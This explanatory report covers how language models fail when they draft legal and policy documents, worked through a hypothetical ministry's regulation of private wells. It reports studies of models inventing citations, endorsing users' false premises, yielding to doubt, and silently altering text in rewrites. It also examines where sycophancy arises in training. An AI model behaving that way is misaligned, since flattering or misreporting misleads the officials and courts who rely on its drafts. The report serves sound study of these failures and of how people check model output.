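# Hallucination, sycophancy and long-document failures when language models draft legal and policy documents

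## How language models write, and what legal and policy documents require

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and use them to produce new text. Lawyers use them to draft contracts and court filings, and officials use them to draft regulations and policy reports. The drafts usually read well, but they can cite sources that do not exist (hallucination), repeat a mistake from the drafter's instructions (sycophancy), lose part of a long record (long-document failure), or carry a slant from the model's training text (inherited bias). These failures do more damage in a document with legal force than in most other writing.

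In a hypothetical case, a health ministry wants to regulate private water wells, which supply households that the public mains don't reach. It needs a 40-page regulation with definitions, testing duties, exemptions and penalties. It also needs a memorandum, citing 40 sources (statutes, judgments, laboratory standards and studies of groundwater), to explain the rules to the minister and to any court that later reviews them. The ministry has already received 600 pages of responses to a public consultation from well owners, farmers, doctors and laboratories. The drafting team has access to a language model.

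### One token at a time

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average token at about three-quarters of an English word. At 300 words a page, the 40-page regulation comes to 12,000 words, or about 16,000 tokens.

A language model writes one token at a time. It takes all the text so far (the instructions, any attached documents and its own output) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list with tens of thousands of entries. It then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the draft reads "The owner of a private well must test the water every", the model might give "year" a probability of 0.55, "six" 0.2 and "two" 0.1, and divide the rest among all the other tokens. A setting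 called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the most probable token. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, identical inputs can produce different outputs even with the temperature at zero, so two officials who submit the same request may get different clauses.

The 0.55 measures how well "year" continues the text, not whether a yearly test would catch contamination in time or whether the parent statute allows the ministry to demand one. The likely word and the right rule often coincide, since the training text contains much sound material about water testing. But the model produces the number of a statute by the same procedure as the word "every". In its *Notice On Model Training* (2024), since replaced by a newer version, Anthropic explained that its models do not store text as a database does and cannot go back to their training data. A model without a search tool therefore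 cannot look up a judgment when it cites one, so it composes the citation.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the technology for policymakers, calls these models reasoning systems and the steps "chains of thought". Breaking a task into smaller steps lets them solve harder problems. However, the model generates the steps the same way it generates the answer, and the reader may never see them.

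### What each stage of training adds

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates this with the sentence about the quick brown fox. Given "The quick brown fox", training raises the probability of "jumps"; given "The quick brown fox jumps", it raises the probability of "over". Each correction slightly alters the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. For a text of n tokens, training looks for weights that make this product large:

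P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor in the product is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. No factor measures whether a statement is true. True statements become more probable only to the extent that the training text contains them or patterns that lead to them.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of development of a model whose data and code anyone can inspect. Pretraining, which used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, produces a program that continues text. If asked to define "private well", the program may reply with five more exam questions, because in its training text one question often follows another.

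Supervised fine-tuning trains the pretrained model to respond to requests. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the later stages of the Olmo 3 recipe, reports using 2.1 million such examples. From these, a model learns to answer a request for a memorandum with a memorandum, including headings and an official tone. It also learns whatever else the examples have in common, so Anthropic advises choosing fine-tuning data carefully and considering its effect on a model's biases.

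Preference training comes next. People, or models imitating them, compare responses to the same request, and training moves the model towards the ones they rate higher. The Olmo 3 recipe uses 150,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A rater can quickly judge whether a draft clause is clear and does what the request asked. Checking whether the statute it mentions is still in force takes longer, and a rater who skips that step may well reward the better-written of two wrong answers.

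Developers often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is rewarded for answers that can be shown to be correct, as in mathematics or computer code. Less of legal drafting can be checked this way. A program can test whether a cross-reference points to a section that exists, but there is no answer key for whether a definition of "private well" covers the wells the ministry has in mind.

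### What the model has in front of it

Training fixes a model's weights, so an amendment that parliament passed last month is not in them. The ministry has to supply it in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic likens the window to working memory. The window has to hold the instructions, the attachments, the conversation so far and the reply.

Context windows have become large. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models, and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that ratio, the consultation record is roughly 240,000 tokens, which is too long for a 200,000-token window but takes up only about a quarter of a 1-million-token one. Long conversations fill the window too. When that happens in Claude, the software summarises earlier messages to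 make room, so a definition the team settled on the first morning may be in the window that afternoon only as a paraphrase, even though the product keeps the full history.

The other way to supply material is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and places the results in the context window before the model answers. The ministry could load the statute book and all the responses into such a collection, and a question about nitrate would bring up a handful of passages on the subject. This gives the model access to recent and specialised text that was not in its training data. Retrieval works only as well as the collection and the search, so if the search misses a farmer's letter, the model answers without it.

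### What sets high-stakes drafting apart

High-stakes drafting means writing a document that binds people or that officials and courts act on, such as a statute, regulation, contract, court filing or policy report. It differs from other writing most obviously in that its wording has legal effect. Changing "must" to "should" in a leaflet about wells changes the emphasis, but in a regulation about wells it may remove a duty that an inspector can enforce.

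In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) judge model-written contract clauses on the premise that the output is both an answer and "potential operative legal language". A polished clause can still omit an essential exception, rely on the law of the wrong jurisdiction or conflict with the contract's own definitions. For instance, a cap on a supplier's liability may need exceptions for fraud and breach of confidence.

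Their scoring method follows from this. They grade each clause on nine dimensions, among them legal soundness, completeness, clarity and fit with the rest of the document, from 1 (ready for use) to 5 (void, illegal or an invitation to litigation). The final grade is the worst of the nine:

R(x) = max s_d(x)

Here x is the clause and s_d(x) is its grade on dimension d. A clause with eight 1s and a single 5 averages 1.4, which seems excellent, but its final grade is 5. Similarly, in the well regulation, if the penalty section exceeds the ministry's powers, 39 sound pages around it do not make the fines valid.

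Each source cited in a legal or policy document has to exist and has to support the sentence that relies on it. A memorandum with 40 sources therefore needs at least 80 checks, and a reader has to look outside the memorandum to do any of them.

A defined term must also keep one meaning throughout a document. If section 2 defines "private well" as a well serving no more than five households, but section 31 uses the term "domestic well", an owner facing a fine can argue that the ministry chose different words because it meant something different. Much of the text that models learn from is ordinary prose, whose writers learn to vary their vocabulary.

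Finally, people rely on the text without seeing how it was produced. The inspector, the well owner and the judge can read the published page, but not the instruction the official typed, the passages the search returned or the paragraph that was lost in the fourth revision. The same is true of people who rely on policy reports, even though these reports bind nobody. A minister who reads that most respondents favoured yearly testing will act on that sentence, and will very rarely open the 600 pages of responses to check the count.

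### The four failures

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucination persists largely because most tests of models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) includes non-existent cases, misquoted statutes and outdated law among hallucinations in legal work. The ministry's memorandum might cite a groundwater judgment, with court, year and paragraph number, that no court ever gave. This is a fabricated citation, a reference to a source that does not exist. If the judgment is real but concerns something else, such as the ownership of a river bed, the reference is a misgrounded citation.

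Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traces most of it to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, whereas earlier work had mostly attributed it to preference training. The definition in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) includes agreeing with a user's premises despite contrary evidence, which is the form that matters most in drafting. For example, an official writes that the parent statute permits fines of up to 10,000 euros when the limit is 2,000, and the model drafts the penalty section at 10,000 without comment. An untrue assumption built into a question or instruction is called a false premise.

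Long-document failure is the loss or alteration of content when a model reads or rewrites a long text. A summary of the consultation might leave out the one response, on page 412, in which a laboratory warns that it cannot process the samples the regulation would require. When rewriting, a model can also make a change that nobody requested and not report it, which is called silent corruption. For example, a model asked only to renumber the sections might also change "30 days" to "30 working days".

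Inherited bias is a systematic slant in a model's output that comes from its training data or from the people who rated its responses. If a model's training text came mostly from countries with large inspectorates, it might propose licences, inspections and fines every time a ministry asks for policy options, and never mention subsidised test kits.

One sentence can contain more than one of these failures. If an official asks for "the case that upheld yearly testing" and no such case exists, an answer that supplies one is both hallucinated and sycophantic, since it invents a case to fit the official's mistaken premise.

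### Why good prose hides them

Articulate prose used to take education and editing, so readers treated polish as an imperfect sign of a competent author. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this reliance through the economics of signalling, in which a signal deserves trust while it is hard to fake. Language models have made polished prose almost effortless to produce, and an expert's opinion and a fabrication can now be equally well written.

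Readers still tend to trust fluent, confident prose, whether or not it is reliable. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) describes this problem in science education and says the real test of a claim is how it fits with what the reader already knows. The same applies in a ministry, where a hydrologist on the team would notice a wrong nitrate limit, but no one could check a claim about 40 sources from memory.

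Language models make few surface errors because spelling follows patterns they can learn, as Kalai and colleagues point out. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, has no such pattern, and the paragraph number of a judgment is much closer to this kind of fact. In a tired colleague's draft, errors tend to occur together, so a misspelt name and a citation without a year put a supervising lawyer on guard, and the lawyer then finds the misread judgment. A model's draft can misread a judgment without containing any of the smaller errors that would alert the lawyer.

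Each failure is also hard to notice for its own reason. The invented judgment has the correct form. The penalty section with the wrong ceiling matches what the official already believed, so the person best placed to question it has the least reason to. The summary reads as complete even though the laboratory response is missing. The slanted list of options looks like common sense because it repeats what most documents of its kind contain.

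### From the decision to the signature

The ministry's work follows a rough order, though the team will move back and forth between steps. An early error, like the false ceiling on fines, can carry into every later step.

1. The team decides which parts of the work to give to the model.
2. An official writes the instructions.
3. The official asks the model for facts and authorities on groundwater, testing and the ministry's powers.
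4. The team uses search and legal research tools to find sources and confirm them.
5. The model reads the 600 pages of responses and summarises them.
6. The team compares policy options and settles the wording of the rules.
7. The team and the model revise the 40 pages, over many rounds.
8. Someone checks the finished regulation and memorandum against the sources.
9. The minister signs, and the ministry publishes. If a well owner then challenges the regulation, the ministry's lawyers also have a brief to file, under the court's own rules.

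## Deciding which parts of the work to give to a model

The ministry can make this choice job by job. For each job, the team compares the time a model would save with the time needed to check its work and the cost of an error that gets through anyway:

G = S − C − qL

G is the net gain in hours, S the hours saved, and C the hours spent checking and correcting. The last term multiplies q, the added probability that an error gets through, by L, the hours of work the error would cause later. Hours are a crude measure of L, since a well owner who pays an unlawful fine also loses money.

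We treat q as an added probability because people also make mistakes without a model. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt-collection cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted default judgment, usually against people who never responded to the claim. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented judgment altogether. The court's attorneys have about four minutes for each case. If a model helps them catch defects they would otherwise miss, q is negative.

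Little published evidence is available for estimating q or L. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, divides the risk of a legal AI tool into how often it fails, how severe the failure is and how likely someone is to catch it. According to Williams, existing studies count failures but do not grade their severity or measure how easily people detect them. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics guidance, Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer may check a tool's output less when prior testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on it, but the profession has no shared body of such tests. The ministry therefore has to make its own estimate, and the kind of job is a reasonable place to start.

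### Sorting jobs by how errors show and how to undo them

The table sorts five of the ministry's jobs roughly from safest to riskiest. Operative clauses are the provisions that create duties, exemptions and penalties.

| Job | A likely error | How someone finds it | How the ministry undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting | A changed word or a lost line | Comparison software marks every difference from the old version | Restores the old version |
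| Plain-language summary for well owners | A missing exemption | An official who knows the regulation reads the two side by side | Corrects the leaflet, though some owners may already have acted on it |
| First draft of the memorandum | An unsupported claim | The team checks and rewrites the draft before anyone relies on it | Deletes the claim |
| Legal research | An invented judgment, or a missing one | Looking up each citation exposes an invented judgment, but only repeating the research exposes a missing one | Corrects the memorandum, and possibly any rule that rests on it |
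| Operative clauses | A definition that leaves out shared wells | Often nobody does until an inspector or a court applies the clause | Amends the regulation and perhaps repays fines |

Legal research ranks low in the table mainly because a model can leave out relevant law. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which are present in the text, from errors of omission, which are not. A reader can catch a misquoted statute by checking it against the original, but can find a controlling judgment that the model missed only by redoing the research, in which case the model has saved no work.

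According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), the tasks that would change the profession most, such as preparing legal filings, are also the hardest to evaluate, so people are most likely to be too optimistic about how well models can do them. If a tool sorts requests for advice into areas of law, a lawyer can compare its labels with the right ones, but there is no list of right answers for checking a legal argument.

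New York's courts already distinguish between tasks when setting rules for AI use. Williams reports that their interim policy for judges and staff treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research, and regards translation and transcription as less sensitive. When the courts' technology division approves a tool, it confirms that the tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task.

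A job's place in the table also depends on how its output is checked and used. Reformatting is safe only if someone compares the result with the original, and a model's draft of an operative clause does little harm while it is one of three versions a lawyer is considering.

### What trials of legal work have found

Most of the controlled evidence that models help comes from studies of law students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). They had 59 students complete realistic tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the work blind. GPT-4 made students much faster on every kind of task, but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently.

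Newer models did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval. Each of 127 students from two American law schools did two tasks unaided, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. The tasks included a client email, a legal memo, a contract and the analysis of a complaint. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. In the working paper, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), quality rose in four tasks, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent, and most tasks took 12% to 37% less time.

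Those quality gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview. The work done with Vincent contained 3, about as many as the students produced unaided. Neither tool improved the one contract in the trial, a non-disclosure agreement. One contract is weak evidence, but it is the task closest to writing a regulation, so the trial gives more support for using a model for the ministry's memorandum than for the regulation's operative clauses.

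In a trial published in April 2026, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz examined different stages of one assignment. About 100 students received five sources on an unfamiliar point of property law. Half of them used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to turn the sources into a memo stating the legal rule, with instructions to check its output against the sources. Their memos were 50% to 70% better than the other group's and took less time, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. Both groups then applied the rule to a client's problem without a model. The students who had used Gemini did better at this stage, although the researchers had predicted that they would do worse because they would have absorbed less of the law.

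Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz speculated that this happened because students, tired at the end of a three-hour session, accepted small wording changes that made precise sentences vague. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, he advises professionals to limit AI to narrow, well-defined parts of a project and to use it less when they are tired or under deadline, as ministry staff often are when they revise clauses.

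The trial by Worledge and colleagues tested review instead of writing. It gave 66 law students debt-collection files like those the Los Angeles court handles, averaging about 55 pages, and asked whether each case met seven legal requirements. Half of the students had an assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and showed the passage behind it. Software had first searched the original file for every quotation and discarded any it could not find. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some on questions that unaided students answered correctly.

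The assistant helped most when the answer was a specific fact somewhere in many pages. For example, students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks in which a person can verify an answer faster than they can find it. They also cite an earlier experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the students' time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time.

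Evidence from practising lawyers is weaker. The law firm Ashurst had more than 400 staff try three tools, and Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says* reports a time saving of 45%, or about two and a half hours, on a first draft. But the firm measured the saving against the lawyers' own estimates of how long the work would otherwise have taken, which can easily be wrong.

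Another approach is to compare a model's finished work with a professional's. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected real tasks from 44 occupations, including law, and had experts in each occupation rank unlabelled work by models and professionals. On the 220 tasks in the published set, Claude Opus 4.1, the best model they tested, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. When the deliverable was plain text, the rate was much lower, at 14% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 22% for OpenAI's GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Some of that gap may come from differences in the tasks, since occupations vary in the kinds of file they produce.

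All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are considerably stronger. In September 2026, on 100 tasks typical of junior lawyers at large firms, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the top average score, 78.7%, in Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates*. (Mercor offers AI labs help with training models for such tasks, so it has an interest in the remaining gap.)

### Whether checking uses up the saving

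Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that models are often of negligible benefit to lawyers because they have no connection to reality and do not show how they reach an answer, while lawyers have duties to be honest and not to mislead a court. The more work a lawyer gives to a model, the more the lawyer has to verify by hand, and the verification cancels the saving. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

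Patwardhan and colleagues put numbers on a similar idea. Suppose an expert asks a model for a piece of work, reviews it, and does the whole job by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, H the time the expert needs to do the job alone, and w the share of cases in which graders preferred the model's work. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and its w was 0.39. This gives

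T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The speed advantage shrinks from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. With the older GPT-4o, for which w is 0.125, the expert would need about 464 minutes and would finish sooner without the model.

By the same formula, with these times, using a model saves time only when w exceeds about 28%. Even a model whose work is always good enough leaves the expert with 113.5 minutes of work, nearly all of it review, so the expert can work at most about 3.6 times as fast. As models improve, review time therefore becomes the main limit on how much time they save.

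Some assumptions in this calculation count against models. It ignores that an expert can often repair a bad draft instead of starting again, and that professionals' own work needs review too. But it also favours models by leaving out errors that the reviewer misses. When experts graded the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's, they rated roughly 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

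Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj's paper offers no new empirical evidence, and that firms adopt these tools for only parts of their files. The objection is fair, and the trials strengthen it. Students in Minnesota were told to check Gemini's output and still finished sooner. However, they had only five sources, all in front of them. Yuvaraj's argument is much stronger for a memorandum with 40 sources that the model chose itself.

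### The arithmetic of 40 citations

Suppose each citation in the ministry's memorandum is wrong (fabricated or misgrounded) with probability p. The chance that all n citations are right is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An error rate that sounds tolerable for one citation can make an error likely somewhere in the document. If each citation in a 40-citation memorandum independently has a 1.23% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad citation is about 39%. At a 5% error rate, that chance rises to 87%, and the memorandum will contain two bad citations on average.

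The formula assumes that errors are independent, so one wrong citation does not make another more likely. In practice errors probably cluster, because a model that knows little about groundwater law may get several groundwater judgments wrong at once. In an extreme case, the 40 citations fall into eight groups of five, and each group has a 5% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The average is still two bad citations per draft, but the chance of at least one falls to 34%, and drafts with any bad citations contain about six on average.

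Clustering also affects spot checks. If exactly two of the 40 citations are bad, a random sample of ten will miss both 56% of the time. It will miss all of a cluster of five 22% of the time. A clean sample of ten is therefore weak evidence that the other thirty are sound. A team that finds one bad citation should closely check the others on the same subject.

The team can compare the time needed to check all 40 citations with the time the model saves. In an invented example, writing the memorandum by hand takes 30 hours. With a model that finds the sources and writes the text, it takes 14, so S is 16. Finding each source and reading the relevant passage takes 15 minutes, or 10 hours for all 40. At p = 5%, the team also expects to replace two bad citations, which takes an hour each. C is then 12, and the model saves 4 hours before accounting for missed errors. If the sources are long judgments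 that take 24 minutes each, checking alone takes 16 hours, so C rises to 18 and the team loses 2 hours.

Even if checkers catch nine in ten bad citations, the chance that at least one survives is still about 18%. When the alternative is an error-free memorandum, the 4 hours saved are worthwhile only if a surviving error would take less than about 22 hours to deal with, and a court challenge would take far longer. If the officials' own memorandum would carry the same 18% risk, using the model adds no risk (q is zero), and the full 4 hours are saved.

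The ministry could also have officials find and read the 40 sources and use the model only to write the text. The model might then save 9 hours instead of 16. But the officials would already know that each source exists and what it contains, so they would only have to check that each sentence matches its source. That might take 5 minutes per citation, or 3 hours and 20 minutes in all. On these figures, the team would save more than 5 hours after checking.

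## Writing instructions without planting false premises

A ministry official instructs the model to "explain why the ministry may inspect private wells without notice." This wording presupposes that the ministry has that power, so the model only has to supply reasons, which it can nearly always do. If the parent statute requires notice, the official receives a persuasive argument for a power that the ministry does not have.

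Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, use the term "premise endorsement" for cases where a model accepts a flawed assumption and builds on it instead of examining it. This is harder to notice than flattery because the response need not state any agreement. One instruction can contain several premises. "Draft the section that fines owners up to 10,000 euros for refusing an unannounced inspection" rests on three: that inspectors may arrive unannounced, that the ministry may punish refusal, and that the statute allows a fine of that size.

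Models sometimes accept premises that they can recognise as false. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested 17 models, partly on questions containing a false assumption. When a model failed to point out the assumption, the researchers asked it directly whether the assumption was true or false. The models answered correctly 51% to 75% of the time. Guessing would score about 50%, so the low end shows little, but the high end suggests that many of the failures did not come from ignorance.

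### Agreement that is not sycophancy

Li and colleagues call a response sycophantic if it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or an assumption; the response moves towards it; and the response becomes less sound as a result, for instance by dropping a caveat. They have tried the rule on only 48 examples, but it separates cases that look alike. Suppose a model tells an official that inspectors must give notice, then changes its answer. The change is a correct response to new evidence if the official has attached an amendment abolishing that duty, but it is sycophantic if the duty still stands and the official has only written "I'm fairly sure we don't need to give notice".

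In tests with known answers, Yang and colleagues distinguish regressive sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, from progressive sycophancy, in which it yields and ends up with a correct one. Only the regressive kind is clearly an error, but the official cannot rely on the progressive kind either, because a model that yields to every objection will also yield to the wrong ones. A better measure is whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones, which Sinha, in *SycoBench-600*, calls correction selectivity.

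Legal work also includes legitimate one-sided writing. If a well owner sues, the ministry's counsel may ask a model for the strongest argument that inspectors need not give notice, and the judge who reads the brief will know whose argument it is. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) studies such openly assigned roles by having models summarise Swiss cases as a judge, a prosecutor or a defence attorney. But the minister expects advice from a memorandum, so a paragraph that would be proper in the brief is misleading there unless it is marked as one side's case.

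### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined which responses people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that, in that study, responses that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A model trained on such choices could learn to agree with the user.

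A well-known incident fits this explanation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT (*This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, 2026). Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's own account, in which the company attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals.

Preference training does not have to push in this direction, though. It typically uses a reward, a score that a second model learns from raters' comparisons. Take a prompt with a false premise. Let p be the share of the model's answers that endorse the premise before preference training, r₁ the average reward for answers that endorse it, and r₀ the average reward for answers that correct it. From the theorem that Shapira and colleagues prove, it follows that light training changes the share by about

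Δp ≈ β p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

where β is the strength of the training. The sign depends only on r₁ − r₀, which in turn reflects how raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If they lean towards agreement, training makes the model more sycophantic, and if they lean towards correction, it makes the model less so.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a model that endorses the premise half the time and about 0.01 for one that endorses it 1% of the time, so the same reward gap moves the more uncertain model about 25 times as far. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) also relates a model's conformity to its uncertainty, which would make obscure points of groundwater law riskier than well-known ones.

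Shapira and colleagues then measured the reward gap between answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief and answers that correct it. For each question, they generated 64 answers of each kind and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the ones where the correcting answers had scored higher.

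### Evidence from each stage of training

Most studies test finished models, so they cannot show when in training the sycophancy appeared. Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, three model families whose developers publish a copy of the model from each training stage. They used three tests. In SycEval, the model answers questions in mathematics and medicine and then receives increasingly forceful rebuttals. In the Perez test, the model reads a description of a user with opinions on politics, philosophy or language research and chooses between two positions, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures whether responses to requests for personal advice validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's framing. In the table, higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

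| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
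| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Such mixed results would be expected if the direction of the change depends on the comparison data. The largest rise after fine-tuning, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on the Perez test, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage in which no rater compares answers.

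The table also shows that fine-tuning affected different kinds of sycophancy differently. It sharply increased agreement with opinions and validation of users, but the pretrained models scored worst on SycEval, the test closest to a legal question with a right answer. Pretrained models often produce malformed text, however, so their scores are less reliable.

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data. They found a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies sycophantic answers, checked that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour, and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. In every family, the four datasets with the highest scores came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

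Two of their findings leave preference training as a possible cause of the pattern. In all three families, the responses marked as preferred triggered the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones. Larger models that had been preference-trained also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so that data may reflect raters' preferences.

Fine-tuning can increase sycophancy even when no raters are involved. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 model responses from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the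 originals'. When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points.

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these versions ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the increase in errors. Instructing a model to be warm in its system prompt (the standing instructions that an organisation sets for all its users) had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, lowering accuracy by up to 14 points when the question contained a wrong belief. A ministry that configures its drafting assistant to be friendly and encouraging may therefore get fewer corrections.

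### From small models to large ones

The Yang study could only use models whose developers publish every training stage, and these are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights. Tests on such models can show that sycophancy does not always begin with preference training and may arise earlier. But they cannot show how much each stage contributes to sycophancy in a current model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, because those companies keep their training data and intermediate versions secret.

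Sycophancy also shows no simple trend with model size that would allow extrapolation. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were more sycophantic. But Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 openly available models and found that larger ones kept their correct answers more often when the user was wrong, though they were no better at recovering from their own errors.

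*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines three models small enough for researchers to look inside. It uses science questions that each model answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, which process text in sequence, the user's opinion began to influence the answer at around layer 12, but the model settled on an answer only from layer 17. The opinion therefore affects which answer the model retrieves. When Chen and colleagues switched off a few of the components that carried the opinion, most of the sycophancy disappeared and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

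Asking "Are you sure?" worked through different components in the model, which suppressed the original answer. An official who keeps opinions out of the instruction can therefore still make the model abandon a correct answer by doubting it afterwards. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that casually phrased feedback sways models more readily than a formal critique, even when the casual feedback offers no justification.

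### Which wordings sway a model

To measure the effect of wording alone, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, put each question to a model twice, once with a nudge towards an answer and once with a nudge away from it. The nudges contain no evidence, so a model that ignores them should answer the same way both times. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

S = log₁₀ [P(answer | nudge towards) / P(answer | nudge away)]

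A score of 0 means the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave an answer ten times as often when nudged towards it. Six models judged 500 moral disputes from an online forum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average score, 0.13, or about 1.3 times as often, and Mistral Large 3 had the highest, 0.52, or about 3.3 times as often.

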